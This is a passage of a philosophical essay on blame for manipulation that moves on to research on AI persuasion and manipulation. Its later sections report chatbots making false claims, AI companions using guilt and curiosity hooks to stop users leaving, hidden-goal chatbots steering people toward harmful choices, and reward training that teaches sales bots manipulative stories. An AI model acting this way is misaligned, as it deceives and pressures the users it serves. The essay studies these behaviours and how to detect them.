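| He lies, and she believes him | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| She knows, and he threatens to make her job miserable | 0.60 | 30 | 0.42 |
| She knows, and he nags until she gives in against her own judgement | 0.60 | 5 | 0.57 |
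| She knows, and nobody presses her | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

These figures depend heavily on *N*. If *N* were 50, the threatened nurse's degree would fall to 0.60 × 20/50 = 0.24. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of *N* is partly subjective and should vary with the situation. When a patient's life is at stake, *N* should presumably be large, because an unpleasant job is a poor reason to risk killing someone.

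The degree also leaves out intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had his act made no difference to it. The colleague would have lied to hide his mistake even if the lie could not affect the patient's health, so he did not intend the harm. A colleague who lied because he wanted the patient dead would have the same degree, 0.60, although most people would blame him more.

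### What the nurse should have believed

The nurse's 0.01 comes from her own estimate of the risk, and relying on that estimate may be too generous to her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who honestly thinks a medicine is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warnings. They would judge him by the probability he would have assigned if he had read them.

Now suppose the nurse knew that her colleague had forgotten to order the other drug and would be in trouble if she waited for it. She took his word as a naive buyer takes a salesman's. If she should have put the chance that he was lying at *q*, she should have put the risk to the patient at

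0.60*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*)

This comes to 0.20 when *q* is about 0.32. So if a sensible nurse would have thought there was about a one-in-three chance that he was lying, this nurse's degree is 0.20 by that standard, twenty times what it was by her own beliefs. The formula works with either probability, and choosing between them requires a view about how suspicious she should have been.

### Why the degrees need not add up to one

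The nurse's 0.20 and her colleague's 0.60 add up to 0.80, or 0.61 if we use the nurse's own beliefs. Each number compares what one person did with what that person could have done instead. The two numbers are therefore not shares of a fixed amount, and neither total means much. If both people had known that the drug would certainly kill the patient, and either could have prevented the death without sacrificing anything, each would have a degree of 1.

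The individual degrees of blame can also add up to far too little. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each correctly expects ten others to overfish, so he thinks his own restraint would make almost no difference. They all overfish and the fish die. Each fisherman's degree of blame is near 0, although together they are clearly to blame.

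Blomberg reaches a similar conclusion about Stringer without the formula. He compares the original story with one in which Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, again with a 0.8 chance of killing him. In both cases, Stringer intends and foresees the same death and brings it about as he planned. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully blameworthy for the killing in both cases, meaning that he has no excuse and that his blame is proportional to the harm he intended and foresaw. Omar is fully blameworthy too. Stringer may have done a further wrong by turning Omar into a murderer.

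Friedenberg and Halpern offer a way to divide a group's blame among its members. They first work out the group's degree of blame by comparing what happened with what its members could have brought about together, allowing for the cost of coordinating. They then divide it using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Each member's share is the amount he or she adds to the group's degree of blame on joining, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time.

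For the nurse and her colleague we need a single probability, so we use the true risk of 60%. If either could have prevented the harm at no cost, the degree of blame is 0.60 for the group and for each of them alone. Whoever joins the group first adds 0.60 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.30 when we average over the two orders. This split is plainly unfair to the nurse because it ignores the lie.

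We can account for the lie through her costs. Suppose she could have discovered the truth only by repeating all the patient's tests, at a cost of 90, and that *N* is 100. Her degree alone is then 0.06. If she joins first, she adds 0.06 and he adds 0.54. If he joins first, he adds 0.60 and she adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders, her share is 0.03 and his is 0.57. These shares add up to the group's 0.60, not to one.

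An influencer can also be less to blame when avoiding manipulation would have been hard for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Len Bowers's suggestion that manipulation by prisoners may be a quiet way of fighting back against a system that has taken their freedom. It adds that children often lack any other effective way to get what they want. The colleague has no such excuse, because he could simply have admitted that he forgot an order.

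### Does a duty to be wary blame the victim?

A nurse owes it to her patients to notice when someone has an obvious reason to mislead her about them. Raising this nurse's degree from 0.01 to 0.20 because she trusted a liar may look like blaming the victim, but her carelessness does not lower her colleague's degree, which is still 0.60. The patient was also a victim, and suffered the physical harm.

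Ana is in a different position when she buys a warranty because the seller lied. If she should have been more suspicious, she was imprudent, but she has wronged nobody, because the loss is hers. Even if she could have avoided the loss, it does not follow that she is to blame for it. The duty to be wary therefore applies mainly to people whose mistakes will hurt someone else.

Even for them, the standard can be too demanding. Cognition and Culture's *Conviction, persuasion and manipulation* points out that someone who makes an explicit claim takes responsibility for its truth. When the colleague said that the patient's heart was healthy, he vouched for that claim, and hospitals could not function if nurses never relied on such statements. The nurse would have had less right to rely on a hint, because nobody would have vouched for anything.

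Acting on suspicion can also do harm. Suppose delaying the drug would harm 5% of patients. The nurse should then wait only if she puts the risk of harm from giving it above 5%, which means putting the chance of a lie above about 7%. Knowing that colleagues sometimes lie would not justify an estimate that high, but knowing that this colleague had something to hide might. If she could check with a quick phone call, a much weaker suspicion would be enough reason to make it.

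How wary someone should be must also depend on her circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that desperate or powerless people may be especially vulnerable to manipulation, and that gaslighting can make a target easier to manipulate again. Suppose the colleague is the nurse's senior and has spent months persuading her that her memory is unreliable. We can't judge her by what a confident nurse would have suspected. Otherwise a manipulator could shift blame to his target by first destroying her trust in herself.

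### Renzo on who should bear the cost

Sometimes a victim can protect himself only by hurting one of the people who threaten him. A person is liable to defensive harm if harming her to stop the threat would not wrong her. Like blame, this liability can be divided, and Renzo asks how manipulation affects it.

In Renzo's main case, Al gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb that will kill many people. Al knows this is false, but he dislikes Clint. Bianca reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint and sets out to do it. Renzo compares this with a case in which a trick of the light misleads her and another in which Al is honestly mistaken. She reasons the same way each time. Sarah Buss has argued that manipulated people can therefore be just as autonomous as people who make ordinary mistakes. Renzo grants this, and he grants that Bianca is equally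 responsible in all three cases.

He still thinks Al's deceit changes Bianca's liability. Under his Pre-emption Principle, someone who culpably or recklessly interferes with another person's deliberation, intending her to act on apparent reasons that don't match her real ones, should bear the resulting harm. Al wronged Bianca by getting her to attack an innocent man, so he owes her protection from the consequences. If Clint can save himself by killing either of them, he ought to kill Al.

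Bianca's protection has limits. If killing Al would not save Clint, Al cannot meet his obligation, and she is as liable as she would be if a trick of the light had misled her. She is also liable for anything she does that would have been wrong even if Clint had really had a bomb. For example, if she could have shot Clint but instead throws a grenade that will badly injure a bystander, Dan, then Dan may harm her to protect himself.

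Most people would choose Al over Bianca to bear the burden anyway, because he is more to blame for the threat to Clint. To show that his principle adds something, Renzo imagines that Al really believes in the bomb, on good but misleading evidence. Al worries that Bianca won't act, so he makes her think the explosion would kill someone she cares about. Given their evidence, the two may now be equally responsible for the threat to Clint, yet Renzo thinks Al should bear the burden because he tricked her. He admits that others may not share this judgement. It is less compelling than the one about the original case, because Bianca would have had good reason to stop the bomb even without the trick.

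The principle is more useful outside self-defence. Renzo says that someone who manipulates a customer into buying needlessly expensive insurance owes her the extra cost. Likewise, Ana's seller should return what she overpaid. If the nurse had no grounds for suspicion, her colleague should bear the whole cost. If she ignored his obvious motive, she responded badly to her evidence, so she should bear part of the cost.

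### Where the law draws the line

Criminal law draws sharper distinctions than the formula. Suppose the colleague wanted the patient dead and the nurse, through no fault of her own, knew nothing about the danger. The law would treat her as his innocent agent and hold him guilty of murder, much as if he had given the drug himself.

If she knew everything and freely chose to give the drug, her choice would normally break the chain of causation between his words and the death. He could still be guilty of encouraging her crime, but she would be the killer. The legal scholar Glanville Williams explained that urging someone to act may make the act far more likely, but does not cause it in the way a stove causes a kettle to boil. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that the second person's intervention must be free, deliberate and informed to break the chain.

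The House of Lords applied this principle in 2007 in *Regina v Kennedy (No 2)*. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The Lords held that a supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely and voluntarily takes the drug. If Kennedy had lied about what was in the syringe, the man would not have been fully informed, and the rule would not have applied. Nagging would be a harder case, because a man who gives in to nagging still knows what he is injecting.

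Blomberg rejects the moral version of this rule. He says that Stringer would escape liability in every legal system Blomberg knows of, though Stringer is as blameworthy as if he had fired the gun himself. There may be good policy reasons for the law's position, such as not wanting to punish people for telling the truth about a murder, but they do not make Stringer any less blameworthy.

The civil law of undue influence protects people who knew what they were agreeing to. A court can set aside a gift or contract that someone obtained through improper pressure or by abusing another person's trust. If an old man signs his house over to the carer he depends on, the court can return it to him even if he understood what he was signing, because the issue is whether the carer may keep what she got in that way. Like Renzo's principle, this moves the loss back to the influencer. The doctrine would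 not help someone who committed a crime under the same influence. The English defence of duress requires a threat of death or serious injury, so a guilt trip could at most reduce the sentence.

### May the manipulator blame his target?

Suppose the colleague tells the hospital's inquiry that the nurse should have checked the patient's notes. If she knew about his motive, he has a point, but she could fairly answer that he is the last person who should make it. Philosophers would say he lacks the standing to blame her.

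King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, describes a television advertisement in which a father angrily asks his son where he learned to take drugs. The boy shouts that he learned it by watching his father. The son may deserve blame, but his father is a hypocrite to blame him. King thinks the father succeeds in blaming his son, though not legitimately. In this respect moral standing differs from legal standing, without which a person cannot bring a lawsuit at all.

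Todd's *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012) uses the idea of standing to blame to argue for incompatibilism. In the paper's example, God has scripted every event in a deterministic world, including a murder by Ernie, who meets all the compatibilist conditions for responsibility. It seems absurd for God to blame Ernie for playing his part perfectly, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not free. A compatibilist might answer that God is too involved to have standing to blame him. Todd replies that involvement removes standing only if it was wrong or reduced the other person's freedom. God did no wrong, because the script produces the best possible world, and compatibilists themselves hold that Ernie is free.

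King objects that if Ernie were not free, nobody could properly blame him, yet it is God's blame in particular that seems peculiar. He also offers a case of involvement that meets neither of Todd's conditions. Charlie takes Linus, who is on a diet and loves sweets, to a restaurant next to a wonderful ice cream shop, and Linus freely breaks his diet. King thinks Charlie may have done nothing wrong but still can't fairly scold Linus.

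Todd could reply that Charlie seems a poor critic because he committed a small wrong by being inconsiderate. King allows that Charlie may have been a bit unkind. If Charlie had taken Linus there because it was the only place open, his scolding would seem less unfair. So the case doesn't clearly refute Todd, but King's point about God's special position doesn't depend on the case.

Paul Russell also separates the target's responsibility from the manipulator's right to hold the target responsible. On his view, someone who covertly controls another person may not blame that person for what he does under that control, but other people may. This would explain why God cannot complain about Ernie, and it does not imply that Ernie is innocent. Russell's view does not cover the nurse's colleague, who did not control her, since she could have refused. King's view does, because it requires only that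 the colleague was involved. By the same reasoning, Iago cannot fairly blame Othello for killing Desdemona, though Desdemona's family can.

The colleague seems to lose standing to blame the nurse only for what he was involved in. He can't reproach her for trusting him, but if she also gave three times the prescribed dose, he may criticise her for that, because he had nothing to do with it. His lack of standing doesn't entitle him to keep quiet at the inquiry. He should report both his own actions and what she knew, and leave it to the patient's family to blame her.

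## Whether AI persuasion works through reasons

In the nurse's story, we could stipulate that her colleague lied and that she believed him. Researchers who study AI persuasion have to find out whether such things happened. They can measure how far people change their minds after talking to a chatbot, but it is harder to tell whether the chatbot informed, misled or pressured them.

Suppose a chatbot gets Ana to raise her estimate of the failure rate from 10% to 25%. An experimenter who compares her answers before and after will measure a change of 15 percentage points whether the new estimate is true or false, so changing someone's mind doesn't by itself show manipulation. Failing to change it doesn't rule out manipulation either, since Irving has still tried to manipulate Tonya even if his guilt trip leaves her unmoved.

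### Facts, true and false

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with large language models. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which position to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. They compared the participants' final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

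The most successful strategy was to focus on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 when the researchers simply told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies from political psychology did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal experience. Strategies that produced more checkable claims generally persuaded better, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of opinion change.

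This looks like persuasion through reasons, since a checkable claim could at least count for or against a policy. But some of the claims were false. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with professionals', rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as accurate, and accuracy tended to be lower where persuasion was greater. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to rely on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate.

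The false claims don't seem to be why these conversations were more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it persuaded people no better than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But they also found no sign across all the conditions that false claims increased persuasion, once they had allowed for the total number of claims. Perhaps a model that has to produce many facts gets more of them wrong.

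In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate. That is about 15 true claims and six or seven false ones, compared with fewer than five true claims and about one false one in the average conversation. On Noggle's Mistake Account, a participant who believed the false claims made mistakes, even if the true ones would have changed her mind on their own. Whether the AI system manipulated her also depends on whether manipulation requires intent.

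The researchers also made models more persuasive in a way that bears on Gorin's view that manipulative influence deliberately fails to track reasons. They trained a separate model to predict how much a reply would change a listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For models that anyone can download, this added 2.3 points of persuasion and made claims slightly less accurate. The system sends a sound argument only when that argument has the highest predicted effect, much as Gorin's candidate Green argues for popular policies because they will win votes. On Gorin's definition, the people who set up such a system could be manipulating listeners even when the reply is true.

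### AI systems against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with human persuaders. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the issues and had weeks to prepare, and the best could win £1,000.

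The first three experiments covered ten UK policy issues. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI systems moved them. For coached debaters, the last column includes only the AI systems in their own experiment.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's further advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
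| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. The researchers had told the model to explain what a donation achieves. These effects are large, but a charity would hope for the same result from explaining its work clearly and honestly.

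To find out why the AI systems did better, the researchers made some of them write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. These systems sent about 55 words after a minute and a half, instead of nearly 300 words at once. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and their advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Participants also rated the arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how well the other party understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much. This suggests that the AI systems' advantage came more from the information they provided than from their charm.

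However, a participant who receives 50 words every minute and a half under the limit reads fewer claims and also has more time to think of objections to each one. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate what they read. We therefore can't tell how much of the advantage came from giving people more reasons and how much from giving them less time to assess them.

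In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. People tend to lose opinions sooner if they formed them without much thought, so the AI systems' effect might have faded faster if they had succeeded by making claims too quickly for people to scrutinize. It did not fade proportionally faster, but so little of either effect remained that the comparison is only weak evidence about how carefully people had thought.

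People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought the other party had made things up, and participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Someone who can't check a claim may still weigh it carefully and reach the wrong conclusion, so these results don't show that the claims bypassed participants' reason. Ana couldn't tell the seller's invented failure rate from a true one, but she calculated correctly from it.

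### Misleading with true claims

Fact-checkers in these experiments rated each claim separately, so they could catch a false statistic but not a misleading selection of true ones.

Suppose that a quarter of laptop models are fragile, with a failure rate of 25%, and the rest are sturdy, with a failure rate of 5%. A thousand people have bought Ana's model. The shop's chatbot quotes 20 of them, all of whom truthfully report that their laptops failed. If these were 20 randomly chosen customers, the reports would be

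(0.25 / 0.05)²⁰ = 5²⁰

or about 95 trillion times as likely if the model is fragile as if it is sturdy, and Ana could be practically certain that it is fragile. But even a sturdy model would have produced about 50 failures, so the chatbot could have found 20 reports like these whichever kind it was. If Ana knows that it would have quoted them in either case, they tell her nothing, and she should still put the chance at one in four.

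If she overlooks the selection, she doesn't need to hear all 20. One report that she takes to be from a random customer raises the probability that her model is fragile to

(¼ × 0.25) / (¼ × 0.25 + ¾ × 0.05) = 62.5%

which is already more than the 7/12 at which she would buy a warranty. A fact-checker would give the chatbot full marks for accuracy.

The number of claims can mislead in a similar way. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why people who hear more claims might change their minds more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. In the first two cases, the listener is weighing what she hears. In the third, she is relying on a rule that may work fairly well with human speakers, who often run out of things to say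 for a bad policy. But if an AI system could produce 37 claims just as easily for the opposite policy, she can't infer from the number which policy is better.

These examples also suggest that a text alone may not be enough to identify manipulation. *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (Kong, 2025), a plan for a doctoral project, proposes labelling about 2,000 comments from an online debating forum as rational persuasion or manipulation, then testing whether AI models can tell them apart. Kong assumes that manipulation depends on fast, automatic thinking, and rational persuasion on slow, deliberate thinking. But Ana might think slowly and carefully about the 20 reports and still go wrong because she doesn't know how the chatbot chose them. Someone labelling the chatbot's message wouldn't know either, because the message leaves out the 950 satisfied customers.

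### Tailoring the message

Many people worry that AI systems will learn enough about each of us to find our weak points. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial opinion and her explanation of it, and trained others on details such as age and party affiliation. Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) cite contrary evidence from Sandra Matz and colleagues, who found in 2024 that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive.

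These comparisons leave out the tailoring that happens in any conversation, where a model without a profile can still answer an objection the participant has just made. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages that the same models wrote. Part of the difference may come from such answers, though a conversation also gives the model room to make more claims.

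Tailoring would not show manipulation in any case, because a good teacher also tailors her examples to what a particular student will understand, just as the nurse's colleague tailors his lie to what a particular nurse will believe. To tell the two apart, we need to know whether the speaker uses his knowledge of the listener to help her see what matters or to find out what she will fail to notice.

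### Manipulative tactics and their success

Akbulut and Elasmar's team, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to measure manipulation as well as persuasion. They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens someone's capacity to reason, either by exploiting their biases or by misrepresenting information. This definition combines the idea of bypassing reason with Noggle's idea of a faulty mental state. They consider the process of manipulation harmful whether or not it succeeds.

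Akbulut and colleagues measured a model's propensity, which is how often its replies contain manipulative tactics, and its efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments in the same conversation might have caused the change.

Researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. One group talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model that also had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent information. A third group read cards instead. Afterwards the researchers asked participants for their opinions again and gave them a chance to act on them, for example by signing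 a petition or staking a bonus payment on an investment.

An AI system checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the model without that instruction. But the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour on policy, though both changed beliefs more often than the cards did.

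The results differed for the other topics. With investments, the model with manipulative instructions more often strengthened beliefs that people already held, but it did no better at reversing beliefs or getting people to stake money. With supplements, it reversed people's preferences more often than the other version or the cards did. Manipulative tactics may therefore help in some cases, but the researchers conclude that one cannot reliably predict a model's success from how often it uses them.

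Some tactics may even have backfired. People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it disparaged outsiders or made them doubt their surroundings. Akbulut and colleagues treat these correlations as exploratory, and causation could run in either direction. A model might appeal to guilt only after a participant has resisted its arguments, in which case the appeal would be correlated with failure without causing it.

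The study provides less evidence about selection. Both versions of the model argued for one side, and the cards were one-sided too, so no group saw a balanced set of facts. The researchers' eight tactics also don't include leaving out the other side's evidence. If the model had truthfully quoted only the 20 customers whose laptops failed, none of the eight labels would clearly have applied.

### When users say goodbye

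Facts matter less when a chatbot tries to keep someone talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied six popular apps that offer friendship or romance with an AI character. They had GPT-4o play a user who chatted briefly with the characters and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye contained an emotional tactic, such as "You're leaving already?" or a suggestion that the character would suffer. The sixth app, a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

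An experiment with 1,161 US adults tested how an AI companion's reply to a goodbye affects how many more messages people send. Each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, chose a goodbye message and received one of six replies. Participants then sent an average of 0.23 further messages if the reply was a polite farewell, 0.93 if it was "Please don't leave, I need you!", and 3.6 if it said the companion wanted to say one more thing before they left.

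De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt, and found that the extra messages were linked to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. Curiosity explains why the offer to say one more thing worked. A participant who stays to hear it has a reason to stay if there is something worth hearing. Otherwise, the reply has given her a false belief, which fits the Mistake Account.

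Anger is harder to classify. Some participants wrote back to complain, and one asked the companion if it was threatening them. An app that counts messages would record these replies as success, although the participants may not have changed their minds about anything. Among the participants who kept writing and whose conversations the researchers examined, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

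About 43% of them answered politely, even when the companion had been clinging or aggressive. If a participant did this because she would have felt rude otherwise, the companion's reply had made leaving slightly unpleasant, as the pressure account describes, and she may have responded sensibly. If she thought leaving would hurt the companion's feelings, and it wouldn't, she made a mistake. Counting messages can't distinguish these cases, because the count is the same in both.

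The absence of guilt may only show that people don't feel guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago, and longer relationships could be different. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users of companion apps describe characters that ended every turn with another question. One man told his companion that her words had made him feel better, and she immediately pressed him to say more about how he felt. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), an analysis of real conversations, conversations went on for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who are already deeply involved may both flirt more and talk for longer.

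### Does it help to tell people?

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether people resist a chatbot's influence better when they can see what it is doing. They recruited people in the US to ask a chatbot for advice, and analysed the results for 488 of them. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer participants towards a harmful conclusion, such as that they should take big risks with their money. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used an interface called DISARM.

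After the third reply, DISARM warned participants that the chatbot might be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled replies that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click on a reply to see the relevant words highlighted, with an explanation of how the tactic might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve.

In the ordinary chat window, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's conclusion on a 100-point scale. With DISARM's disclosures, they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Participants who used DISARM also thought much worse of the chatbot's ethics and intentions, but their willingness to act on its advice fell by less. Their confidence in their beliefs rose as much as the other participants' did.

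Most participants who used DISARM did not confront the chatbot. They argued with what it said in 28% of their messages, challenged its motives in fewer than 5%, and showed no resistance in about 40%. However, people may discount a chatbot's advice without accusing it of manipulation.

DISARM relied on labels of the chatbot's tactics that an ordinary user's software would lack. Smith and colleagues made the chatbot choose its tactic before writing each reply, and they took the labels from that plan. When two researchers independently tried to identify the tactics in 100 replies from the text, they agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either of them. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would not share its chatbot's plans, so a practical version would need a much better way of detecting tactics.

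Because both groups talked to a manipulative chatbot, we also don't know how people would react if DISARM wrongly accused an honest one. They might reject sound advice just as readily. The study had no group that received only a general warning, so it can't show how much the detailed explanations added.

Labeling a message as AI-generated may do much less. Hackenburg and colleagues report that earlier research has not found that such labels make messages less persuasive. Klenk's distinction between hiding a message's origin and hiding its purpose or mechanism may explain the difference. A listener who learns that a machine wrote an argument still doesn't know whether it selected the facts to inform her or to sell her something. DISARM disclosed the chatbot's aim and methods, as the hypothetical disclosure test requires influencers to imagine doing.

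### Which account fits?

The political experiments offer little support for a literal bypassing account, because participants asked questions, read claims and changed their minds more when they read more claims. That account would fit better if further research showed that speed and volume persuade people by leaving them no time to think. The Mistake Account fits the finding that people accepted false claims about as readily as true ones. An account on which people fail to reason about the speaker fits the DISARM experiment, in which people changed their minds much less once they knew that the chatbot had a hidden aim. But DISARM also pointed out faults in the chatbot's messages, so it may have worked by correcting mistakes about the subject.

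Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could replace strong arguments with weak ones of the same length, give people corrections and missing facts afterwards, or tell people how the speaker chose its claims but correct none of them. The table shows the results we would expect under each explanation.

| What the researchers change | People aren't weighing the arguments | People have false beliefs about the subject | People don't allow for the speaker's aims |
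|---|---|---|---|
| Use weaker arguments | Little difference | Less persuasion | Less persuasion |
| Supply corrections and missing facts | Opinions mostly stay changed | Opinions mostly change back | Opinions mostly change back |
| Reveal how the speaker chose its claims | Little difference | Little difference, if the claims still seem true | Less persuasion |

If opinions stayed changed after all the corrections, we would still need to know whether the original arguments were good. A person who has learned something true and relevant should not change back. The second comparison therefore needs a group that receives a fair summary of the evidence from the start, to show what people conclude when nobody steers them.

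Even these comparisons could miss the seller who designs a test for fragile laptops. His customers understand the test, make no mistake and would buy the warranty after a full explanation. We have to examine how he chose their evidence to find what is questionable about his influence. This is easier with an AI system than with a human seller, because researchers can run the same system many times. They could give a shop's chatbot the records of a fragile laptop in some conversations and those of a sturdy laptop in others, and see whether it recommends the warranty every time.

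## Intent and responsibility when the influencer is an AI system

Suppose researchers run this test on the shop's chatbot and find that it recommends the warranty whatever the records show. It also tells hesitant customers about a student whose laptop died the night before an exam. Nobody decided that it should do this. The shop wanted a chatbot that would sell more warranties, and the developer trained one by rewarding it for sales. We would call a salesman manipulative if he behaved this way, but the chatbot may not have been trying to do anything.

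### How training rewards influence

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses manipulation that no designer intended. A system may imitate manipulation in its training data, such as guilt trips in novels and internet arguments. If its training rewards clicks, purchases or approval, it may also learn to manipulate people to get them. Carroll and colleagues say a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training.

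A much simplified chatbot shows how this works. When a customer hesitates, it can either state the failure rate, after which 4% of customers buy, or tell the exam story, after which 10% buy. It starts by using each reply half the time. In every round of training, a program multiplies each reply's share by its success rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. After *n* rounds, the ratio of exam stories to failure rates is

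(0.10 / 0.04)ⁿ = 2.5ⁿ

The story therefore makes up 71% of replies after one round and about 99% after five. The program has no information about why the story works. Real training adjusts billions of numbers rather than two shares, but it also strengthens whatever earned reward.

A system can also gain by changing a customer now so that she is easier to sell to later. Suppose Ana visits the shop's website twice. If the chatbot answers her questions plainly, it has a 10% chance of a sale on each visit, or 0.20 expected sales in total. If it uses the first visit to make her anxious about her devices, its chance is 5% on that visit but 30% on the next, or 0.35 expected sales in total. Training on total sales would therefore favour making her anxious, while training on immediate sales would favour plain answers.

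Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from a system's actions to whatever they affect and on to its reward. Here a path runs from the first message through Ana's anxiety to the second sale, so the system has an incentive to control her anxiety. Designers could make the system ignore that path by training the chatbot as if its first message had no effect on her later choices. Making her anxious would then score only 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, less than giving plain answers.

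This change would not affect the exam story, which is rewarded immediately. The longer-term incentive may also return if the company tries several chatbots and keeps the one that earns most over a year. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because a system may never try the tactic that would be rewarded. Carroll and colleagues point out that social media companies have had to deliberately rank angry posts and clickbait lower. This suggests their systems had learned to promote such posts, though user demand may be part of the explanation.

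### Does manipulation require intent?

On Noggle's account, a manipulator tries to lead someone astray. If the chatbot has no intentions, it therefore cannot manipulate Ana, and we should describe it as a faulty instrument, like a grocer's scale that reads too heavy. But unlike the scale, the chatbot can become more misleading because misleading people earns its operator more money.

Another option is to say that machines manipulate in a looser sense. Klenk cites Sven Nyholm on speaking as if AI systems manipulate people, and Jessica Pepp and colleagues on defining manipulation without mentioning intent. Biologists talk this way when they say that an anglerfish deceives its prey. We still need to know which kinds of influence by AI systems should count as manipulation.

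*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) gives an early definition of manipulation by AI systems. This DeepMind paper is about systems that act only by producing text, which safety researchers had studied less than systems that act in the physical world. It defines a system's message as manipulative if a person responds in a way that benefits the system because the message bypassed her deliberation, gave her a faulty mental state or put her under pressure.

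"Benefits" here means that the response helps the system score better on the objective its designers trained it to pursue. We can check this without deciding whether the system has intentions, and the check separates manipulation from error. If the chatbot gets a failure rate wrong, it has made an error if the mistake loses a sale, but it has manipulated the customer if its training rewarded it for sales and the wrong figure produces them.

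The definition combines the bypassing, mistake and pressure accounts, so it inherits their doubtful cases. It may cover frightening but accurate warnings about smoking, and a joke that depends on a momentary false belief. Kenton and colleagues accept that it may be too broad, but for safety's sake they would rather know about all of these cases. Klenk objects that designers need to know which kind of manipulation they are preventing. For instance, a disclaimer may work against hidden influence but not against pressure.

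The definition is too narrow in one respect. A model that has learned only to predict text may copy a guilt trip from a novel. The reader's response doesn't affect the model's score, so the guilt trip would not count. This is one reason Carroll and colleagues think we have to look at the whole training process, including the data, and not just the objective.

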